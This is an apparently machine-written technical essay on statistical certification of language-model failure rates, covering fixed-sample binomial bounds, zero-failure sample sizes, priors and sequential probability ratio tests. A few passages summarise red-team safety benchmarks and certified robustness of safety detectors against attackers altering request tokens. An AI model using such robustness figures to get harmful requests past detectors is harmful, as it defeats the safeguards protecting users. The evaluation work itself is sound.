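# Sequential and adaptive sampling to cut the query cost of certifying language models

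## Certifying a language model by sampling, and what a query costs

A statistical certificate for a language model is a statement, at a chosen confidence, that the model fails on at most a given share of the prompts in a stated population. To obtain one, an evaluator runs the model on randomly drawn prompts, labels each output as acceptable or not, and uses the number of failures to calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. The expense comes from the number of runs, which increases when the evaluator wants to rule out rarer failures. Sequential and adaptive sampling are ways to reach the same guarantee with fewer runs. Sequential sampling uses the results so far to decide when to stop testing, and adaptive sampling also uses them to choose what to test next.

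### The set-up

The evaluator starts from a prompt distribution D, which is a rule for producing prompts at random. It might be a log of user requests from which a program picks entries, or a template with randomly filled slots. The model M turns a prompt x into an output y. A judge J then returns 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, name three kinds of judge: a list of banned words, a trained classifier and human moderators. One run of the model on one prompt, together with the judging of its output, is a query. The failure rate p is the probability that a random query ends in a failure:

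$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\left[J(x,y) = 1\right]$$

The threshold p0 is the failure rate that the certificate must rule out. The error level alpha is the highest probability the evaluator will tolerate of certifying a model whose failure rate is p0 or higher.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such prompt distributions and describes the usual certification procedure. The evaluator draws N prompts independently from the same distribution, runs the model on each, counts the good outputs and computes a confidence interval. Most earlier work uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact bound for a sample size fixed in advance. Its example requirement is that responses to harm-eliciting prompts be safe with probability at least 0.99, which corresponds to a p0 of 1%. Independent sampling also requires the judge to start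 afresh for each output, without cached answers or memory of earlier cases, and to behave the same way throughout the test.

A single draw can contain more than one prompt. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, and a bias detector gives one verdict on each set of responses. In a safety test of three-turn conversations, a conversation fails if any of its replies is unsafe. In both cases, the evaluator must run the model several times to get one yes-or-no result for the statistics.

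The choice of the distribution D matters as much as the choice of model. *Lumos* (Chaudhary et al.) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, by showing it simulated driving scenes and asking whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. From 200 scenes at clear noon, it certified with 95% confidence that the model answers correctly between 78% and 88% of the time. In heavy rain, the interval was 3% to 10%. A certificate for clear noon therefore gives no assurance about heavy rain, and a certificate for a mixture of the two would depend on the proportion of rainy scenes.

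### What the certificate guarantees

The guarantee concerns the testing procedure. If the evaluator applied it to a model with a failure rate at or above p0, it would lead to a certificate with probability at most alpha, whichever such model it was:

$$\Pr_p(\text{certify}) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } p \ge p_0$$

This guarantee is weaker than a 95% probability that the certified model is good. If a developer submits a hundred different bad models to a test with an alpha of 5%, about five may pass, and every certificate issued is then false. The share of certified models that are good depends on the mix of models submitted, which alpha does not measure.

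The procedure is designed to limit the probability of certifying a bad model, but it can also fail to certify a good one. The probability of this second error depends on how far the true failure rate lies below the threshold p0 and on how many queries the evaluator can make. With a p0 of 1% and an alpha of 5%, 299 queries without a failure are enough to certify a model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 queries. Under a rule that allows no failures, it would then not be certified, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence that a model is bad. The evaluator can lower this risk by planning a larger sample that allows a few failures.

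A fair comparison of methods holds both error probabilities fixed and counts queries. Otherwise, a test that uses half the queries could look better even if it rejects many more good models.

### Which prompt, and which output

The result of a query is random for two reasons. The evaluator draws the prompt at random, and the model then usually samples its output at random, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful answer on another. If q(x) is the probability that the model fails on prompt x, then the failure rate p is the average of q(x) over the prompt distribution, so p accounts for both sources of randomness.

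Very different models can have the same failure rate p. One model might fail every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while another might fail 1% of the time on every prompt. Both have p = 1%, and a test that takes one output from each fresh prompt cannot distinguish them. The difference may be large for users. Someone who repeats a request a hundred times will probably get a failure from the second model whatever the prompt, but will get one from the first model only if the prompt is among the 1% on which it always fails.

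*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two with the law of total variance. For yes-or-no outcomes the formula becomes

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}_x[q(x)] + \mathrm{E}_x[q(x)(1-q(x))]$$

The first term on the right is the data variance, which comes from the choice of prompt, and the second is the prediction variance, which comes from sampling the output. All the variance is data variance in the first of the two models above and prediction variance in the second. With N prompts and K outputs for each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is the data variance divided by N plus the prediction variance divided by NK. For a fixed total of NK runs, this is smallest when K is 1, meaning each prompt is run only once. Repeating prompts helps only when new ones are hard to obtain, for example because a person has to write them. Outputs from the same prompt also no longer count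 as independent draws from D.

Published failure rates average over different things. Nazeri and colleagues study q(x) for one fixed prompt, so only the output is random, whereas the earlier work they contrast this with averages over prompts. In one of their examples, they observed no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0, with nothing else changed. Temperature is a setting that determines how often the model picks less probable tokens. In contrast, the driving tests in *Lumos* used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, so q(x) is either 0 or 1 and only the scene is random.

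Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, certify a different quantity, the share of prompts on which the failure probability is high. They counted a prompt as risky for a model if its failure probability was at least 10%, and found with 95% confidence that each of five open models was at risk on at least 42% of prompts from a distribution designed to extract private email addresses. This implies that p is at least 4.2% for each model, since it fails at least 10% of the time on at least 42% of the prompts.

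Confusing these quantities can change a conclusion. In a privacy test with similar prompts, Chaudhary and colleagues bounded the average probability that Qwen-3 (4B) leaks an address between 24% and 48% over the model's whole distribution of possible outputs. When they took a single output per prompt under the model's default settings, the interval was 1% to 6%. The gap arises because the two tests used different output distributions, not because the second took only one output per prompt. Over many prompts, single outputs fail at the average rate of the distribution they come from. A certificate therefore has to specify the decoding settings along with the prompts.

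### Why researchers in verification turned to sampling

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a network for every input in some region, usually by calculating how ranges of input values propagate through its weights. For small image classifiers, this can give certainty without any sampling. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues argue that such methods do not carry over to language models, because the calculations do not scale to networks of this size and the ranges widen so much that the result is often useless. The methods also require access to the weights, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not give, and each model design would need its own verifier. Sampling requires only the ability to send prompts and read outputs.

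The aim of certification has also changed, from proving that a model never fails to estimating how often it fails, which can be done by sampling. In their work on bias, Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that there are about 10<sup>10,000</sup> possible texts of up to 2,000 tokens. They assume that a model will fail on some of them, because attackers keep finding examples. If they are right, no valid proof could show that the model never fails. The estimated failure rate describes average behaviour under D and does not bound what a determined attacker can find.

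Proofs are possible in some cases. The BEAVER verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues computes guaranteed bounds on q(x) for one prompt without sampling any outputs. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and separately adds up the probability of the finished responses that pass and of those that fail. The remaining probability is the gap between the lower and upper bounds. In tests of code security and toxicity, this took about two minutes per prompt on models with up to 70 billion parameters. But the responses were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation grows with length. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on models they can only query. Wadhwa and colleagues also could not go through all prompts, so they sampled 300 per task at random and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval.

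### The price of a query

The cost of a query has up to three parts: running the model, running an automatic judge, and the time a person spends labelling the output. The largest part varies from test to test. When Chaudhary and colleagues profiled *Lumos*, waiting for the model took 99% of the computation time. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, the model runs cost an estimated 1,812 dollars and the judging 1,131 dollars, or 38% of the total. More than half of the judging bill came from a stage that built scoring rubrics and checked the sources of the answers. In *FutureSim* (2026), which simulates agents forecasting world events, matching one answer automatically costs less than half a cent, but a full simulation needs more than 10,000 matches, which cost up to 50 dollars in total. Running the model costs about 50 dollars per simulation for the cheaper of two models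 billed by the token and 150 for the other. Where only a person can recognise a failure, labelling may well be the most expensive part.

Running a model on a short question now costs almost nothing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance.

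Falling prices do not cancel the growth in sample sizes, though. Each tenfold reduction in p0 multiplies the number of queries by about ten. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the evaluator would have to wait about 11 months for them to offset that increase. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after a performance level first becomes available, which lengthens the wait to about 18 months. These prices are also for a fixed level of ability, whereas a developer about to release a new model has to test that model at its current price.

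Agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools, are much more expensive to run. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the cost of running three frontier models on five sets of agent tasks as of June 2026. Dividing by the number of tasks gives $0.74 to $12.48 per run. Smaller models cost less, but 1,000 runs of a planning agent built on GPT-5.4-mini can still cost up to hundreds of dollars (*HGM-Dual*, 2026). The table below multiplies some of these prices by roughly 3/p0, the smallest number of queries that can support a certificate at 95% confidence. It leaves out the cost of judging and assumes that the model does not fail on any query.

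| One model run | Cost per run | p0 = 1% | p0 = 0.1% | p0 = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science question, mid-2026 (Roodman and Bye) | 0.0004 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 12 |
| Cheapest agent run (Shi and colleagues) | 0.74 | 222 | 2,220 | 22,200 |
| Most expensive agent run (Shi and colleagues) | 12.48 | 3,744 | 37,440 | 374,400 |

*All amounts in US dollars.*

One response is to shorten each run. Shi and colleagues train classifiers that monitor an agent and stop it once its success or failure seems clear. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, this cut the number of steps by 26% and shifted an agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points. That is harmless for ranking agents, but it invalidates a certificate with a p0 of 1% unless the evaluator corrects for it, because the shift is larger than the threshold.

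Some methods reduce the number of queries, or of the expensive parts of a query, by changing when the evaluator stops. A model that fails on six of its first twenty prompts has no realistic chance of being certified at a 1% failure rate, so stopping there saves model runs, judging and human labels. Other methods draw more prompts from the areas where failures are likely, then correct for the imbalance. This can also save all three, but only if the evaluator knows or can find out where the failures are.

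The last possibility is to learn more from each draw than a single yes or no. BEAVER does this by computing bounds on q(x), but it needs hundreds of passes through the model for each prompt. More often, the evaluator combines a cheap automatic score on every output with human labels on a few of them. This reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of model runs.

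## Fixed-sample binomial bounds at low failure rates

If an evaluator fixes the number of queries n in advance and draws the prompts independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The probability of at most k failures is

$$F(k; n, p) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

A model with a higher failure rate p is less likely to produce only a few failures. In 1934 the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson used this fact to turn an observed number of failures into a bound on p.

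### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The one-sided upper bound U is the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of exactly alpha:

$$F(k; n, U) = \alpha$$

If all n queries fail, U is 1. With one failure in 299 queries and an alpha of 5%, U is about 1.6%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of at most one failure in 299 queries.

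Software usually calculates U as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n - k. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses such bounds to decide whether to change the scoring rubric of an automatic grader, stresses that the beta distribution is only a way to do the calculation and does not express a prior belief about the failure rate.

The evaluator issues a certificate if U is at most p0. *Available Guardrails* (2026), on systems that may decline to answer, starts from an equivalent condition that is more useful for planning:

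$$U \le p_0 \iff F(k; n, p_0) \le \alpha$$

The evaluator can therefore compute c, the largest number of failures that still allows a certificate, before running any queries. A model with failure rate p then passes with probability F(c; n, p). The choice of c keeps this probability at or below alpha when p = p0, and the probability falls as p rises, so any model with a failure rate of p0 or higher passes with probability at most alpha, as a certificate requires.

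The two-sided version also gives a lower bound and allows an error of alpha/2 at each end. With no failures, its upper bound is 1 - (alpha/2)<sup>1/n</sup>, the formula Nazeri and colleagues use for language model outputs. They note that the two-sided interval has a weakness for rare failures, since its lower bound stays at zero until the first failure appears. This does not affect a certificate, which uses only the upper bound. But an evaluator who takes the certificate from a two-sided 95% interval needs 368 queries without a failure for a p0 of 1%, while the one-sided 95% bound requires only 299.

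### Zero failures and the rule of three

With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, so (1 - U)<sup>n</sup> = alpha and

$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 - U) is close to -U when U is small. At 95% confidence, ln(1/alpha) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

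Solving for n instead gives the number of clean queries needed for a given threshold:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1 - p_0)}$$

The table gives this number and the sample sizes for plans that tolerate one or two failures.

| Threshold p0 | No failures, 95% confidence | One failure, 95% | Two failures, 95% | No failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 4,603 |
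| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million | about 4.6 million |

Lowering alpha to gain confidence adds fewer samples than lowering the threshold p0 by the same factor. Cutting alpha from 5% to 1% raises the sample size n by about half, since n grows only with the logarithm of 1/alpha. Cutting p0 by a factor of five multiplies n by five.

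### Why Hoeffding's inequality is far worse here

Many machine learning papers use Hoeffding's inequality for their error bounds. It applies to any independent values between 0 and 1, and it bounds the probability that the observed failure rate falls short of the true one by ε or more:

$$\Pr\left(\hat{p} \le p - \varepsilon\right) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To certify a model after a clean run, the evaluator sets ε to p0 and requires the right-hand side to be at most alpha, which gives n ≥ ln(1/alpha)/(2p0²). Because p0 is now squared, each tenfold reduction in p0 multiplies the sample size by a hundred. At 95% confidence, a p0 of 1% requires 14,979 clean queries, which is 50 times the Clopper-Pearson number. The requirement rises to about 1.5 million queries at 0.1% and about 150 million at 0.01%, which are 500 and 5,000 times the corresponding Clopper-Pearson numbers.

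Hoeffding's inequality wastes samples at low failure rates because it doesn't account for the small variance there. A yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 - p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The inequality has to hold for that case too, so its bound is no tighter at p = 1%, where the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes how the width of a good interval depends on p. When the sample contains many failures and many successes, the width shrinks in proportion to the square root of p(1 - p)ln(1/alpha)/n. When the expected number of failures is around one, as in certificates for rare failures, the width shrinks much faster, in proportion to ln(1/alpha)/n.

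Hoeffding's inequality works well for rates near 0.5. In one of Voráček's examples, 1,000 draws are enough to distinguish a rate of 0.5 from one below 0.4, with an error probability of about two in a billion. The relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound is sharper, and with zero failures it equals the exact binomial probability, (1 - p0)<sup>n</sup>.

The Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply when a query returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Chaudhary and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined *Lumos* with BEAVER, which returns bounds on the failure probability of each prompt. They used a Bernstein bound, which takes the variance into account, with 50 samples and an error level of 5%. Because they estimated both a lower and an upper limit from the same samples, they allowed each an error of 2.5%.

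### What a strict plan costs

The 299-query plan rejects a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% about 26% of the time. The evaluator can use the condition from *Available Guardrails* to calculate such rejection rates in advance for any plan. The next table lists them for the three plans with a p0 of 1% and 95% confidence.

| True failure rate | 299 queries, no failures | 473 queries, at most one | 628 queries, at most two |
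|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Probability that the model receives a certificate.*

To pass the strict plan 90% of the time, a model needs a true failure rate of about 0.035%, one twenty-eighth of the threshold. For a model at 0.1%, the longer plans are probably worth the extra queries, because 628 queries reduce the risk of a wrongful rejection from 26% to 3%. Models close to the threshold need many more queries. A model at 0.5% has an 80% chance of passing only if the evaluator plans about 1,940 queries and tolerates up to twelve failures.

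The evaluator has to choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose someone starts with 299 queries, sees one failure, and switches to the 473-query plan. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of being certified rises from 5% to 7.6%. Sequential tests, the subject of the next section, allow repeated looks at the data by accounting for them in the calculation.

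### No rule can certify a shorter clean run

A natural hope is that a cleverer stopping rule could certify a flawless model after, say, 200 queries. It cannot, at least with independent draws and an alpha of 5%. Suppose that a rule issues a certificate whenever the first m queries are clean. It may check the results after every query and stop at any point. Now apply it to a model whose failure rate is exactly p0. The first m queries are all clean with probability (1 - p0)<sup>m</sup>, and the rule then certifies a model that it should reject. To keep the error level, it must satisfy

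$$(1-p_0)^m \le \Pr_{p_0}(\text{certify}) \le \alpha$$

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(alpha)/ln(1 - p0), the minimum number of queries needed to certify a model when none of them fail. The Clopper-Pearson plan that allows no failures already achieves this minimum, so a sequential rule can't use fewer queries on a run without failures. A rule that stopped after 200 queries without a failure would have a 13% chance (0.99<sup>200</sup>) of certifying a model whose true failure rate is 1%.

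The limit also applies to records with failures, provided that whenever the rule certifies a record, it would also certify any record of the same length with fewer failures. If such a rule certifies after m queries with one failure, it must also certify after m queries with none, so m is at least 299.

The proof depends on three conditions: the evaluator draws independently from D, learns only a yes or no from each query, and wants a guarantee that holds for every model whose failure rate is at or above p0. Importance sampling drops the first condition by drawing from another distribution, BEAVER drops the second by computing probabilities, and a Bayesian analysis drops the third.

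### What a prior contributes

A Bayesian might object that 299 is too many because the calculation leaves out what the evaluator already knows. Few people would start by assuming that a carefully trained model is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 0.1% of the time. A Bayesian evaluator expresses such knowledge as a prior distribution over p, updates it with the results, and issues a certificate once the probability that p exceeds p0 is at most 5%.

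The beta distribution with parameters 1 and b makes the arithmetic easy. Its density is proportional to (1 - p)<sup>b-1</sup>, so a larger b puts more weight on low failure rates, and the prior probability that p exceeds p0 is (1 - p0)<sup>b</sup>. Each clean query multiplies the density by another factor of 1 - p. After n clean queries,

$$\Pr(p > p_0 \mid n \text{ clean queries}) = (1-p_0)^{b+n}$$

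This is the zero-failure formula with b + n in place of n. For a p0 of 1%, the evaluator needs b + n to be at least 299. A uniform prior has b = 1 and reduces the number of queries from 299 to 298. A Beta(1, 200) prior reduces it to 99, because the prior has the same effect as 200 clean queries. A Beta(1, 299) prior reduces it to zero, so the evaluator could certify the model without testing it.

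Before any queries, the Beta(1, 200) prior, which has an average failure rate of about 0.5%, gives the model an 87% chance of being below the 1% threshold. If the evaluator certifies after 99 clean queries, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time passes with probability 0.99<sup>99</sup>, or 37%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a common default that puts extra weight near 0 and near 1. It brings the number of clean queries needed down to about 190, and a model that fails 1% of the time then passes with probability of about 15%.

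The 5% in the Bayesian calculation and the 37% are both correct. If the failure rates of submitted models followed the Beta(1, 200) distribution, only 5% of the models with 99 clean queries would have a failure rate above 1%. A user may well care more about this share of bad models among those certified than about alpha. But the prior is difficult to justify. It could rest on 200 clean results from an earlier version of the model, but only if the new version fails no more often than the old one, which is usually what the test is meant to check. A prior based on a developer's confidence in its own model is harder to defend, since the developer benefits from the certificate.

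### Why the bound is conservative, and what randomisation gains

The Clopper-Pearson bound's probability of error is often below alpha. Voráček explains that n queries can give only n + 1 different failure counts, and so only n + 1 intervals. The probability of error can therefore equal alpha for only a limited number of values of the true failure rate p. His smallest example has two draws and an alpha of 5%. Restated for failures, the upper bound is 77.6% after no failures, 97.5% after one and 100% after two. If p is below 77.6%, the bound cannot be wrong. If p is 90%, the bound is wrong only when neither query produces a failure, which happens 1% of the time.

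The share of the allowed error that a certification test leaves unused depends on the sample size. Suppose that an evaluator has a budget of 400 queries for a p0 of 1%. Allowing one failure would require 473 queries, so the evaluator can certify only if there are no failures. A model with a 1% failure rate then passes with probability 0.99<sup>400</sup>, or 1.8%, which leaves 3.2 percentage points of the 5% allowed error unused.

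Voráček's randomised version, which builds on work by Stevens from 1950, uses them up. The evaluator draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and counts only a fraction W of the probability of the observed result. The upper bound after k failures becomes the largest p for which

$$\Pr_p(K < k) + W \cdot \Pr_p(K = k) > \alpha$$

where K is the number of failures in n queries. If W is 1, this is the ordinary bound, and for any smaller W it is lower. In the 400-query test, a clean run still always leads to a certificate, and a run with one failure now does so 44% of the time. A model at exactly 1% then passes exactly 5% of the time. A model at 0.1% passes 79% of the time, up from 67%, with no extra queries.

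Voráček proves that the randomised interval has exactly the stated confidence and that no other valid interval excludes wrong values more often. Among intervals without randomisation, the Clopper-Pearson bounds are the shortest. He applies the randomised interval to randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. The gain there is largest when the answer is almost always the same, which corresponds to a very low failure rate.

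Randomisation gives shorter clean runs only a chance of a certificate, so the zero-failure minimum still holds. After 200 clean queries, that chance is 37% for a p0 of 1%. But two evaluators with identical results can reach opposite verdicts. Someone could also keep drawing W until the model passes, so the evaluator would have to commit to a single draw that others can check. It is simpler to choose a sample size that uses nearly all of the allowed error. With 299 queries, a model with a 1% failure rate passes 4.95% of the time, so randomisation would add almost nothing.

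### Sample sizes in published tests

Several published certificates for language models use samples too small to rule out rare failures. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certified six models against producing dangerous instructions in conversation. For each scenario, they defined four ways of generating conversations at random, drew 50 conversations from each and calculated a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate. With no failures in 50, that interval runs from 0 to 7.1%, and a single failure raises the upper end to 10.6%. The zero-failure interval was the median result for Amazon's Nova Premier in the cybercrime scenarios under two of the four methods, and the lowest median in the main results.

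A model that fails in 2% of conversations still has a 36% chance of getting through 50 of them without a failure. The sample was still large enough for the paper's main purpose, which was to show that some models fail often. For DeepSeek-R1, the highest median interval ran from 72% to 94%, so 50 conversations were enough to show that the model is unsafe in these scenarios.

In their work on bias, Chaudhary and colleagues also used 50 samples at 95% confidence. Their best average bounds on the probability of an unbiased result were 93% to 100%, which allows a failure rate of up to about 7%. They justify the sample size with an experiment on Mistral 7B, in which the average bounds changed little beyond 50 samples. That is weak support for using 50 samples on a model with few failures, because when no failures are observed, the upper bound on the failure rate keeps falling in proportion to 1/n,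 from 7.1% at 50 samples to 3.6% at 100 and 1.8% at 200.

Computing time helps to explain the choice. Chaudhary and colleagues took one to two minutes to produce each certificate, and using 2,995 samples would raise that to one to two hours. They produced certificates for 298 sets of prompts, with up to three kinds of prefix added to each. For a single model, this comes to 894 certificates and 15 to 30 hours of computing. With 2,995 samples per certificate, the same work would take five to eleven weeks.

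Safety benchmarks are larger but still too small to certify low failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 73% chance of passing all 313 StrongREJECT prompts and a 59% chance of passing all 520 AdvBench prompts, treating the prompts as roughly independent draws. A clean result on AdvBench gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. The largest suite in the review, with 2,100 prompts, gives a bound of 0.14%, which is still too high to certify a threshold of 0.1%.

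These bounds require counts of trials and failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and found that some cannot be converted into a bound. A reported 0% without the number of trials or the rounding rule might not mean zero failures. For example, four failures in 1,000 queries round to 0%, but their upper bound is 0.9%, three times the bound for zero failures. Other reports give counts that cannot be used as n in the binomial formula, which needs independent draws from the stated distribution. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each.

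At the other extreme, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a million samples for each prompt. Chen and colleagues tested safety detectors, which are language models instructed to flag harmful requests. Before the detector sees a request, a program randomly masks or replaces some of the request's tokens, and a second model tries to restore the text. Chen and colleagues used the share of samples that the detector flags to calculate how many tokens an attacker could change without getting the request past it. They certified 50 prompts per configuration, each with a one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson bound. The full set of configurations took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

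Such large samples are useful because a guarantee against each additional changed token requires a much lower miss rate. When the program masks 10% of tokens, the detector's miss rate must be slightly below 10% for a guarantee against one changed token, slightly below 1% for two, and below about 0.005% for four. At 99% confidence, 100,000 samples without a miss are just enough to establish the rate for four tokens. The detector's alarm threshold prevents a guarantee against five, however many samples the evaluator draws.

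This fits what Chen and colleagues found when they recalculated their bounds for smaller samples, keeping the observed success rates. The average number of tokens covered under masking fell from 1.64 to 1.39 with 10,000 samples per prompt, but stayed at 1.64 with 100,000. For the detectors in this comparison, the other nine tenths of the original samples therefore tightened the bound without changing the average guarantee.

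The 99% confidence applies to each prompt separately. Across 50 prompts, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 39%. Dividing the 1% error level by 50 would give 99% confidence in all 50 bounds at once. When no failures are observed, this would require about 85% more samples per prompt for the same bound. That increase is far smaller than the tenfold cut that the smaller sample allows.

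## Sequential probability ratio tests

With a threshold of 1%, switching from the 299-query plan to the 473-query plan after one failure raises a 1% model's chance of a certificate from 5% to 7.6%. The increase is the probability of passing at the second look:

$$0.99^{299} + \left(299 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.99^{298}\right) \cdot 0.99^{174} \approx 0.050 + 0.026 = 0.076$$

The first term is the probability of no failures in the first 299 queries. The second is the probability of exactly one failure in those queries and none in the next 174. A third look at 628 queries, with up to two failures allowed, raises the total to 9.3%. An evaluator who kept adding looks indefinitely would be certain to certify the model, because random fluctuations would eventually bring the failure count within any limit that allows a 5% error at each look.

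The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha among the planned looks. With two looks at 2.5% each, the evaluator needs 368 clean queries, or 555 queries with one failure. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% then passes 3.9% of the time. The correction leaves some of the allowed error unused because it does not account for the overlap between the looks, and the unused amount grows with the number of looks. A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) allows a look after every query.

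### Wald's test

The sequential probability ratio test came out of weapons testing in the Second World War. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts that a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected to a plan that fixed the number of firings for comparing two shells. He argued that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds which shell was better. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published the solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

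In addition to the threshold p0, the evaluator chooses a lower failure rate p1, at which the model should pass. A second error level, beta, limits the probability of rejecting a model at p1, as alpha limits that of certifying one at p0. To reject a model here means only to end the test without a certificate. After n queries with k failures, the evaluator calculates how much more probable the record is under p1 than under p0. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio Λ is

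$$\ln \Lambda_n = (n-k)\,\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} + k\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Each clean query raises it slightly and each failure lowers it a lot. The evaluator certifies the model when Λ reaches an upper limit A, rejects it when Λ falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise runs another query. Wald's recommended limits are

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The error rates hold despite the constant checking because of how the limits restrict the records that can lead to a certificate. Every such record is at least A times as probable under p1 as under p0. Adding up the probabilities of all these records gives

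$$\Pr_{p_0}(\text{certify}) \le \frac{1}{A}\,\Pr_{p_1}(\text{certify}) \le \frac{1}{A}$$

The sum covers records of every length, so repeated looks need no further correction. The same argument, with the two rates swapped, bounds the probability of rejecting a good model by B. The guarantee also holds for every failure rate above p0, because turning a clean query into a failure can only lower Λ, so a worse model is never more likely to pass.

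To guarantee an error of at most alpha, the evaluator can set A to 1/alpha, which is 20 for an alpha of 5%. Wald's limit is a little lower, 19 if beta is also 5%, because he assumed that the ratio lands exactly on a limit when the test stops. It usually jumps past the limit, which statisticians call overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's limits guarantee only that the error is at most alpha/(1 - beta) for bad models and beta/(1 - alpha) for good ones. The true errors are often well below the targets. In a QuantEcon simulation with targets of 5% and 10%, they were 1.2% and 2.2%, but a single observation carried so much evidence that the test ended after 1.59 observations on average.

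When failures are rare, the test's false-certification rate can actually exceed alpha. For example, with p0 = 1% and p1 = 0.01%, a run with no failures reaches Wald's limit of 19 after 296 queries. This is fewer than the 299 queries a zero-failure test needs, so the sequential test certifies a model with a 1% failure rate more than 5% of the time. With a limit of 20, it needs 302 queries without a failure.

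### A worked example: 1% against 0.1%

Suppose p0 is 1%, p1 is 0.1%, and both error rates are 5%. Each clean query adds ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905, to the log-likelihood ratio, and each failure subtracts ln 10, or 2.303. The test ends when the log-likelihood ratio reaches ln 19, or 2.944, or falls to ln(1/19), or -2.944.

The test certifies a model after 326 queries if it has no failures. Each failure increases the number of clean queries needed by 2.303/0.00905, or about 254. One failure is never enough to reject the model, but a second is if it comes early.

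| Failures so far | Certificate at query | Rejection if the latest failure comes by query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | never |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |
| 4 | 1,348 | 696 |

By Wald's identity, the average final value of the log-likelihood ratio equals the average number of queries times the average change per query. For a model at 0.1%, the average change is 0.999 × 0.00905 - 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674. If the test ends exactly on a limit, and on the right one 95% of the time, the average final value is 0.9 × 2.944 = 2.65. Dividing this by the average change gives an average test length of about 390 queries. For a model at 1%, the average change is -0.0141 and the average final value is -2.65, so the test takes about 190 queries on average.

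Overshoot makes both averages too low. It is small at the upper limit, since each clean query moves the ratio by less than 1%, but a failure can carry the ratio far past the lower limit, by 0.88 on average for a 1% model. Counting every sequence of failures that ends the test gives true averages of about 415 queries for the good model and 247 for the bad one. By the same count, a 1% model passes 5.1% of the time, slightly more than intended, and a 0.1% model fails to pass 2.3% of the time. Raising the upper limit to 20 brings the 1% model's pass rate below 5% and lengthens the clean run from 326 queries to 332. Fischer and Ramdas also offer a correction that enlarges each step as far as the guarantee allows, but the steps toward a certificate are so small here that it has almost no overshoot to recover.

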